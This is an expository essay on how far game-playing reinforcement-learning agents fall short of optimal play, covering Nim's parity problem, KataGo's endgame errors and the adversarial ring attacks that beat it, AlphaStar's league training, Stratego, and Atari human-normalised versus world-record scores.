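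An agent can win from the empty board without playing correctly in every position, though. *Training a Connect Four Agent*, the tutorial for the open-source program AlphaZero.jl, measures the program's mistakes on collections of positions sorted by difficulty. The program's developer wrote in the forum thread *I posted a new alphazero replica on github* that even the full agent, with search, barely got its mistake rate down to 20% on the hardest collections. Another developer in the thread had reported 10% for a network without search, a figure that AlphaZero.jl's developer doubted.

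### Nim, where the best move takes a minute to work out

Finding the best moves in Connect Four and Chomp takes a computer, but a person can find Nim's by hand using a rule. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find the winning move, write the size of each heap in binary and look at the columns. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in the others. The player to move is losing exactly when the nim-sum is zero. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

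| Heap | Binary |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 |
| 3 | 0011 |
| 5 | 0101 |
| 7 | 0111 |
| 9 | 1001 |
| Nim-sum | 1001, or 9 |

The nim-sum isn't zero, so the player to move can win by making it zero. That requires flipping the first and last of the four binary digits of one heap's size. Flipping the first digit of 1, 3, 5 or 7 would make the heap larger, which the rules forbid. Flipping both 1s in the heap of 9 gives 0000, so the only winning move is to remove that whole heap.

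According to *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks* (2024), Harvey Friedman proposed Nim as a challenge for AI in 2017. A program would have to discover perfect play without being told the rule for it. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tried this with AlphaZero's method and found that learning broke down with only seven heaps.

### Why the rule is hard to learn from wins and losses

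The difficulty comes from parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of one column, so changing any digit in that column reverses it.

In most games, partial knowledge improves a network's predictions. A network that has only learned to count chess pieces can predict many results, because the side with more pieces usually wins, and it can then refine that estimate. In Nim, partial knowledge does not help in this way. Suppose there are five heaps, each with a random size from 0 to 7, and one is hidden. Exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the hidden heap makes the nim-sum zero, so the chance of a lost position is 1 in 8, the same as if all five heaps were hidden. A network that accounts for only four of the heaps therefore predicts no better than one that accounts for none.

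Self-play adds a second problem, because AlphaZero labels every position with the final result of its game. If a player in a winning position makes a mistake and loses, the position goes into the training data as a loss. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gives a formula for a simplified version of this noise. If every move has an independent chance ε of switching the winner, the result of a game is the correct label for a position L moves from the end with probability

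(1 + (1 − 2ε)^L) / 2.

Random games of Nim last about 10 moves with five heaps and 16 with seven. If ε is 10%, the label on the opening position is right 55% of the time with five heaps and 51% with seven. Real mistakes don't always switch the winner and aren't independent, as Riis points out, so the formula only illustrates how quickly the signal can fade.

In chess, a learner can average over many noisy results and still find that an extra queen helps. Parity is much harder to learn from noisy data. Zhou and Riis report that in their earlier work, *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a network trained with a modest share of wrong labels could only guess the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

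Each problem makes the other worse. A network that can't judge positions guides the search poorly, so the search picks poor moves, and games full of poor moves supply more wrong labels. Normally in AlphaZero's training loop, a better network produces better games, which improve the network further.

Kong and colleagues found wrong results of this kind in games their agents played after training. In Connect Four, the plain agent won from 14% of the positions it should have lost. But noise can't fully explain their results, because on 9×10 Chomp the plain agent won from 3% of such positions, while the labelled agent, which played far better, won from 14%.

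Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used value iteration with a network in place of the table. The training targets came from the network's own estimates one move ahead instead of from final results. On Connect Four and on Hex, a game of connecting two sides of a board, this method learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero. The Connect Four agent looked only one move ahead and scored slightly below an AlphaZero agent that ran 512 simulations a move. Training took about two hours, compared with two days for AlphaZero. Less noise in the targets could account for the better values, although the two methods also explore differently.

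### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis started every game of Nim from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read, because it can in principle compute parity. They compared the network's outputs with the nim-sum.

| Heaps | Positions in the game | Value output correct | Policy output's favourite move |
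|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Just over 60% | Closer to random |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Almost the same as random |

A network that predicted "won" for every position in the five-heap game would also be right 90% of the time, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move. The policy output is more informative, and it deteriorates just as clearly.

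The agents kept improving against their own earlier versions for a while even as this happened. The seven-heap agent's Elo rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before it stalled.

On the five-heap starting position, the network gave the correct move, removing the heap of nine, a probability of 97.9%. In another position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight. In more than 4 million simulations, the search visited the winning move about nine times. The game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that checked them all would have found the winning move far sooner.

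In one six-heap position, the agent found the winning move with more search. That move had less than 1% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after 4 million. On the seven-heap starting position, however, the policy output was nearly uniform and the value output was close to zero for every move. The winning moves there are to take three counters from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven or eleven from the heap of thirteen. After 4 million simulations, neither of the last two had much more than 1% of the visits. For the heap of nine, Zhou and Riis list the visits for taking seven counters instead of three, apparently by mistake.

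One experiment tested whether the network or the self-play loop was at fault by replacing the network with a table that has a separate entry for every position. In five-heap Nim, the table eventually ranked a correct move first in about 80% of positions, roughly twice the network's rate. Self-play therefore produced useful experience on this small board, but the network failed to turn much of it into correct moves.

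Zhou and Riis also changed the rules so that each player could take only from certain heaps. The best policy is then to take one counter at a time, since the player who runs out of counters first loses. The network learned this within ten rounds. They take the contrast as evidence that parity is the obstacle. This evidence is rather weak, because "always take one" is about as simple as a strategy can be, and a network might learn it faster than the strategies of many games that don't involve parity.

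The experiments also used a small network, with only 128 units in the LSTM's shared layer, and a small search, with 50 to 100 simulations per move in training. Zhou and Riis say they aimed to diagnose the difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero's method can't learn Nim. They suggest trying newer versions of the search and networks that ignore the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim.

### Champions and experts

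Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. An expert also plays correctly in every position that legal moves can reach.

An agent can be a champion on a Nim board without being an expert on it. On a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, the nim-sum is 2, and the winning first move is to remove the heap of two. Every later move removes one of the single counters, so neither player has a meaningful choice again. An agent can therefore become a champion by memorising one move. To be an expert, it must also handle positions in which the heap of two is still there and some of the single counters are gone. The right move then depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even, so the agent must compute the parity of a hundred digits.

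A champion has no optimality gap from the starting position, even if it plays badly from other positions. The labelled agent on 10×11 Chomp roughly fits this description, since it played 60 perfect games from the starting position but made mistakes in random positions.

An agent can't always be a champion without being an expert, though, because the opponent chooses half the moves. In many games, no opening lets a player avoid every position it doesn't know how to play. On the 9×10 Chomp board, for example, almost every position can still arise after a winning first move.

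Parity can also matter in chess, for example when having to move is a disadvantage. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that mimics a small game of Nim and tested Leela on it. The policy output gave 50.4% probability to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the value output was right, and the search corrected the choice within a few simulations. The seven-heap Nim agent didn't have a good value output to rely on.

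### Showing the network more than one position

Riis proposed giving the network the previous position as well as the current one. The best move in Nim depends only on the current position, but knowing the previous one can make that move easier to compute.

Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero. The opponent reduces the 5 to 4, changing only its last binary digit. The player can restore the zero by changing the same digit in another heap, for example by reducing the 3 to 2. The player only has to compare the positions before and after the opponent's move and match the change, without counting digits across all the heaps. This works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so it doesn't help the player find the first winning move.

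Riis tested the idea on Nim positions with 20 heaps, using a million labelled examples. A network given two positions learned to restore the nim-sum to zero, while one given a single position mostly failed.

Riis also proved that one class of networks can't play Nim perfectly on boards of every size from the current position alone. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights and thresholds come from a fixed range. A limited number of inputs is always enough to switch on one of their units, whereas parity depends on every input. The theorem doesn't cover many ordinary networks, including the LSTM that failed on seven heaps, because an LSTM takes more steps when the board is longer. So Riis leaves open what caused the failures in ordinary training.

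On a small fixed board, a network can represent perfect play. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose designers calculated its weights directly, without training. It plays correctly in all 512 positions of Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters.

Nobody has yet shown that seeing two positions lets an agent learn Nim by self-play. Riis's networks learned from examples labelled with the correct moves, and Riis leaves self-play to a separate study. The multi-frame agents that Kong and colleagues trained on Chomp did no better than the plain ones, and did worse on the 9×10 board. They point out that this doesn't refute the proposal for Nim. A move in Nim changes only one heap, so the change in the nim-sum follows directly from it. But a move in Chomp can shorten several rows at once, and comparing the boards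 before and after doesn't reveal a similarly simple reply.

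## Go and StarCraft II: strong agents that can be beaten

Nobody has solved Go on the full 19×19 board, and StarCraft II is even further from being solved, so researchers can't compare an agent's whole games with perfect play. They can still prove that an agent plays imperfectly by finding an opponent that reliably beats it from a fair start.

### What a reliable win proves

Both games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A two-player zero-sum game has a value, the expected result when both sides play optimally, and an optimal player can expect at least that much against any opponent. If the players swap sides between games, as in the paired games of the chess finals, an optimal player scores at least 50% on average. So an opponent that scores well over 50% against an agent in a long series shows that the agent isn't optimal, even if the agent beats everybody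 else.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's exploitability as how far above the game's value the best possible opponent can score against it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. An agent that plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each averages 0 against a copy of itself. But an opponent that always plays paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round against it. No opponent can do better, so the agent's exploitability is 0.1.

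Nobody can compute the best possible opponent in Go. Any opponent that beats the agent still gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

A loss doesn't prove that an agent made a mistake if the agent started at a disadvantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, which Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts at about 18 points. Even a perfect player could lose from that far behind. Shin had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

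### KataGo against an exact endgame solver

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. It follows AlphaZero's method, with many changes that make training cheaper.

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Late in the game, the settled stones divide the board into small areas that can be analyzed separately. A solver can work out each area exactly and combine the results, so researchers can determine the best possible play for some full-board positions.

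Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame problems from a book by Berlekamp and Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also tested KataGo on a modified version of the problems with clearer borders between the battles, and on two larger sets of positions derived from that version. The table shows how often KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

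| Set | Positions | Weak network alone | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of problem C.11 | 371 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A visit is the same as a simulation in the chess programs. The larger sets are much easier because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two.

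More search didn't solve the hard problems. Husna and Müller doubled the search limit ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the two hard sets. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In the modified problem C.11, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. It gave winning and losing moves similarly high chances of success, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. In problem C.3, it rated every move below 40%, including the only winning one, and after 25,600 visits almost all its search was going to a losing move.

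Husna and Müller also played KataGo, with the strong network and 500 visits a move, against the solver. KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time when it started from positions in the perfect games, and every time when it started from the parts of C.11.

Experts designed these puzzles to be difficult, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary games. But the errors show that the strongest open-source Go program can lose a won endgame. Husna and Müller mention a similar case in awari, a board game that Romein and Bal solved in 2002. Two leading awari programs that people had thought almost perfect turned out to play a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

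### Why KataGo settles for any winning move

The solver also computes how much each move gains in its local battle. If one move gains clearly more than all the others, it is optimal and the solver can play it without searching further. On the parts of C.11 where such a move exists, the strong KataGo network with 100 visits always chose a winning move, but it chose the move of highest local value only 73.8% of the time. On the perfect-game positions, it chose a winning move 97.6% of the time and the move of highest local value 85% of the time.

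In a hypothetical Go endgame, two battles remain. Whoever moves first in battle A gains 3 points, and whoever moves first in battle B gains 2. White is to move and leads by 1.5 points elsewhere. If White takes A and Black takes B, White wins by 2.5. If White takes B and Black takes A, White wins by 0.5. KataGo's value output is trained to predict who wins, and White wins with either move, so this training does little to distinguish between them.

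If White leads by only 0.5 points instead, taking A wins by 1.5 and taking B loses by 0.5. A program that hasn't learned the difference between the battles will sometimes take B and lose. Husna and Müller found KataGo making this sort of mistake, preferring a simple capture to a move worth slightly more.

When two moves both win, choosing the one that wins by fewer points doesn't lower the return, just as winning slowly doesn't in chess. But this tendency may explain why KataGo goes wrong on the hard problems, where the margin is half a point.

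### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves in those games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The adversary's search differed from AlphaZero's only in how it predicted the opponent's replies. AlphaZero uses its own network for this, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so it searched for moves that work against KataGo, even if a better player would refute them.

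The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions without search. As it began to win, they moved to stronger versions and deeper searches.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing while behind on points under the rules in force, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass couldn't change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

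The researchers repeated the training against the patched KataGo, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a ring. It gets KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save its stones but plays elsewhere, as if they were safe. Its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

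| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps because it sometimes reaches the capture in time, but the network's value output is wrong in most of the positions leading up to it.

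At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of the games. An optimal player would win at least half if each side played Black and White equally often, so KataGo's exploitability would be at least 47 percentage points, and higher if a better adversary exists.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned its method by studying its games and used it without a computer's help, so the method doesn't depend on calculating sequences too deep for people to follow. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent.

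Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, and people have used ring attacks to beat several more. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

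### Three defences, and what beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings of stones. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the updated program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, 27% at 65,536. KataGo's developer added positions from its games to the training data. Another adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, with a larger, more elongated ring.

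Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, already a superhuman level, though it did worse against deeper searches. The rule rarely affects the best move in ordinary games, so self-play does little to teach the network when it does.

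For another defence, the team trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo against that adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. At 256 visits, each new version of KataGo beat the adversary from its training in more than 95% of games. But the last adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had not trained against the intermediate versions and used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack, though not safe.

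For the remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. In a vision transformer, any point can draw on information from any other. The new network reached roughly the level of top professionals through self-play, but an adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring.

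That result rules out convolution as the only cause. A transformer may still be able to judge rings, and Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would succeed. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs and loses to the ring adversary far less often than its starting rate of 70.44%. But KataGo also learned to beat known adversaries, and its main difficulty was with new ones.

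David Wu, who created KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions that used to give it trouble, but he still regards the problem as unsolved. Rings vary in size, in the number of empty points around them and in how they interact with other groups, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples, although people usually understand the idea after seeing a few.

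### Why self-play leaves the weakness in place

How much a weakness costs an agent depends on who it plays. If a kind of position arises in a fraction f of games and lowers the agent's chance of winning by c when it does, the average cost is

f × c.

Suppose rings that matter arise in one self-play game in 10,000, and an agent that misjudges one always loses the game. The mistake then lowers the agent's win rate in training by 0.01 percentage points. An adversary that can bring about such a ring in every game raises f to 1, and the agent loses every game by making the same mistake.

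Correcting the mistake improves training results very little while f is so small. When a ring does appear in self-play, the opponent has the same network, so it is also likely to evaluate the stones as safe and may never try to capture them. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the wrong evaluation. For the same reason, the agent's rating against its own earlier versions may keep rising without revealing the problem.

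Wu's example is a rule that works well enough in ordinary games for a network to rely on it. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and a group with two real eyes is safe. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for some ring-shaped groups, where two eyes that look false keep the whole group alive. A network trained almost entirely on other groups would do very well by applying the rule everywhere.

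A mathematical argument suggests that self-play should avoid this. In fictitious play, each new player learns the best response to the average of all previous players, and in two-player zero-sum games that average approaches an unexploitable strategy. But the proof assumes a true best response at every step, so the guarantee no longer applies if training misses a winning reply. KataGo's self-play evidently didn't find the ring attack, while an adversary trained only to beat KataGo found it with about a seventh of the computing power.

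A possible remedy, then, is to train agents partly against opponents whose only job is to find their weaknesses. DeepMind had tried this in StarCraft II three years before the attack on KataGo.

### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and fights in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their agent AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game takes thousands of actions.

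Trial and error alone fails in StarCraft II. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will play worse if it tries building aircraft at random, because aircraft help only after a long sequence of correct decisions. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating recorded human games, which made it better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then improved it, with a penalty for behaving too differently from the network trained on human games and, in some games, a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

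Self-play had another problem in StarCraft II, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains using rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It beats its latest version every time and makes no progress. The team responded with a league of agents that play different opponents:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play themselves and past members of the league, and meet the opponents that give them trouble more often.
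- Main exploiters play only the current main agents and look for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the league as a whole.

The league had three main agents, one for each race, along with three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, to measure what each part of the method contributed.

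| Training | Elo of the main agents |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters too | 1,824 |

Human data made by far the largest difference. Without it, the agent was rated below the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, at 418. Exploiters added another 284 Elo points, a lead that corresponds to an expected score of about 84%.

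However, an agent can have a high Elo rating even if it has forgotten how to beat some of its past versions. An agent trained by plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of an agent that also played past versions. But the plain self-play agent's lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other agent.

AlphaStar's developers capped how fast it could act, to keep the contest with humans fair. Training with a higher cap produced a weaker agent. An agent with a higher cap can still act slowly, so its best possible play can't have become worse, and the loss must have come from training. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent learned to control units precisely but learned fewer strategies.

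AlphaStar's final agents played anonymously on the game's public server in 2019 and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. They ranked above 99.8% of players, but some humans still ranked higher, so the agents fell short of the best play on record.

There is some evidence that the league made the main agents harder to exploit. The main exploiters won less often as training went on, and the main agents did increasingly well against test opponents from outside the league. But as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, the public games don't measure how AlphaStar would cope with someone who had studied it, because opponents didn't know whom they were playing and couldn't practise against it. DeepMind quotes Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, as saying he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

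OpenAI Five learned the five-a-side game Dota 2 by self-play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none in a version with fewer characters to choose from. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for several days, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. Dota 2 involves chance and hidden information, so even an optimal team would sometimes lose, and the few dozen losses don't prove that OpenAI Five played badly. Losing most of its games against one team would have proved a weakness.

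### Stratego and other games with hidden information

Hidden information changes optimal play. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when one of their own pieces fights it. If a player always bluffs in the same situation, opponents soon learn to expect it, so good players randomize their choices. The right frequency for a bluff depends on how often the player makes the same move without bluffing, and self-play tends to cycle around these frequencies without settling on them.

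For years AI programs fell short of the best human Stratego players, despite research that cost millions of dollars. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, closed that gap with Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. Early in self-play, they make large policy updates, restrained by a strong regularisation term. They reduce both in proportion as training goes on, which damps the cycles. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search tests moves against many such predictions.

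Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match was a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's anonymous games because Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned more for each win or draw. A program built with the same methods also beat three leading players of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, over four series of 50 games.

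Plain self-play can also produce strong agents in these games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent to play Generals.io, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map. They trained it for a week on four graphics processors, rewarded it only for winning, and averaged its weights over time to get a stronger final policy. The agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

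None of these matches shows that the agents are hard to exploit. Go players had been training with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found the ring attack before their adversary did. Human experts could easily miss a similar weakness in a Stratego or Generals.io agent over a few hundred games. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of each agent would be a much harder test.

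## Atari and other benchmark tasks: how far agents fall short of the best score

Most Atari games have no opponent that can adapt to exploit an agent's weaknesses, as opponents can in Go and StarCraft II. In these games, an agent falls short by scoring less than it could have. How large the shortfall looks depends on which score researchers choose for comparison.

### The human baseline, from DQN to Agent57

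The Arcade Learning Environment is an emulator that lets programs play more than 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The agent sees the screen and chooses a joystick action, and its reward is the change in the score.

According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), DQN first reached human-level play in six games. In 2015 its developers applied the same network and algorithm to 49 games, and it played at roughly human level or better in 29. Games with long stretches without reward, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a problem.

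Scores run to tens of points in Pong and to millions in Atlantis, so researchers put them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random).

Each game has a fixed score for random play, which counts as 0%, and another for the human, which counts as 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists random and human scores of −20.7 and 14.6 for Pong, and 1.7 and 30.5 for Breakout. The human was a professional games tester who, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had about two hours with each game.

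In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to score above 100% in all 57 games of the standard set. Its lowest score was 101%, in Skiing. Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learnable Behavior Control* that Agent57's developers reported the highest scores it reached during training, which overstates the performance of an agent whose scores fluctuate. Agent57 also needed about 100 billion frames per game, or about 53 years of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

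### Games with a highest possible score

In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins, and the return is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the most an agent can earn is 21. Breakout ends when the player reaches 864 points, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026).

Some agents reach these limits. In the results that Fan and colleagues compiled, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, averages 21 in Pong and 864 in Breakout, as does LBC, the agent they built. An agent can average 21 only if it loses no points, so these two have no visible optimality gap in Pong (although some Pong agents earn their points through a shortcut).

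On the human-normalised scale, the perfect score is 118% in Pong and 2,994% in Breakout, because the human tester was good at Pong and poor at Breakout. A very high percentage can therefore mean that the tester played badly, and it doesn't show how close the agent is to the best possible score.

A top score just below a million may reflect the size of the game's score counter more than how well the game can be played. LBC scored exactly 999,999 in seven games, including Asterix and Road Runner. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) found in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that when the score in Asterix reached a million, the emulator gave the agent a reward of minus one million. Their agent was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded score kept dropping to somewhere between zero and a million.

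In the scores compiled by Fan and colleagues, the same agents do much worse in some other games. Go-Explore, one of the agents in this table, returns to promising situations it has already reached and explores from there.

| Game | Human tester | Agent57 | MuZero | Go-Explore | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Breakout | 30.5 | 790 | 864 | 774 | 864 |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
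| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 9,352 | 0 | 24,758 | 2,500 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 18,756 | 0 | 7,875 | −1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 79,716 | 15,300 | 69,976 | 15,100 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −4,203 | −29,968 | −4,185 | −5,903 |
| Training frames | – | 100 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion |

Go-Explore scored more than twice as much as Agent57 in Montezuma's Revenge, so Agent57 was far from the optimum there even though it had beaten the human tester. MuZero got perfect scores in Pong and Breakout but no points in Montezuma's Revenge.

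### How many world records have agents broken?

Toromanoff and colleagues argued that a tester's score is a poor basis for calling an agent superhuman. They looked up the human world records, which exist for 58 of the games they tested. On the human-normalised scale, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is about 99,300%.

Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six later improvements, had a median score of about 200% on the old scale. On the new scale, where random play is 0% and the world record is 100%, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games.

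Rainbow's original test conditions also made the games easier. Atari games on the emulator are deterministic, so an agent can memorize a good sequence of actions. Toromanoff and colleagues prevented this with sticky actions, where the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. They also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life, and made it choose from all 18 joystick actions even in games where only a few have any effect. Under these rules, Rainbow's median fell to 2.6% and it beat one record.

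The usual tests also stop a game after 30 minutes, while people have set records over several hours. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so it could play optimally for half an hour and still finish far below the record. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit and tested an improved agent, Rainbow-IQN. It beat 4 of the 58 records, with a median of 3.1%.

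In 2023, LBC raised the number of human world records beaten on Atari games to 24, with a hundredth as much training as Agent57. It trains three policies together and chooses its actions during training by mixing them. A separate controller selects the mixture, favouring those that have earned high returns but sometimes trying rarely used ones. When Fan and colleagues replaced the controller with a random choice of mixtures, scores fell considerably.

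The rise from 4 records to 24 may overstate or understate the progress, because the rules changed. LBC played without sticky actions, which makes a record easier to beat, but with a 30-minute limit, which makes it harder. It scored below the human tester in six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Surround.

In 2025, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* still listed LBC as the leading agent, with scores that averaged 76.67% of the way from random play to the world record. This average is generous, because scores of up to 200% in some games can make up for low scores in others.

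The same agent's performance can look very different on the human-normalised and record-normalised scales. The table shows this for GDI-H³, a predecessor of LBC. The human-normalised scores come from Fan and colleagues, and the record-normalised ones come from *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

| Game | GDI-H³'s score | Compared with the tester | Compared with the record |
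|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 14,649 | 579% | 1.4% |
| Asteroids | 760,005 | 1,627% | 7.2% |
| Alien | 48,735 | 703% | 19.3% |
| Atlantis | 3,837,300 | 23,640% | 36.1% |
| Bowling | 205 | 132% | 65.8% |
| Boxing | 100 | 833% | 100% |
| Battle Zone | 824,360 | 2,230% | 102.9% |

In Atlantis, the agent did 236 times as well as the tester but got only about a third of the way to the record. In Berzerk, it did nearly six times as well as the tester but got only a very small part of the way to the record.

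### Why agents miss points

Some of the shortfall comes from the reward agents were trained on. Because scores vary so much between games, DQN's developers clipped every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which made training more stable but meant that a large reward counted no more than a small one. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares in Bowling because knocking pins down one at a time produced more separate rewards.

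That agent may have been close to optimal for the clipped reward while playing Bowling badly. Its low score is weak evidence that training failed to maximise reward, because the score wasn't the reward it received. Many later agents compress large rewards instead of clipping them, so a larger reward still counts for more.

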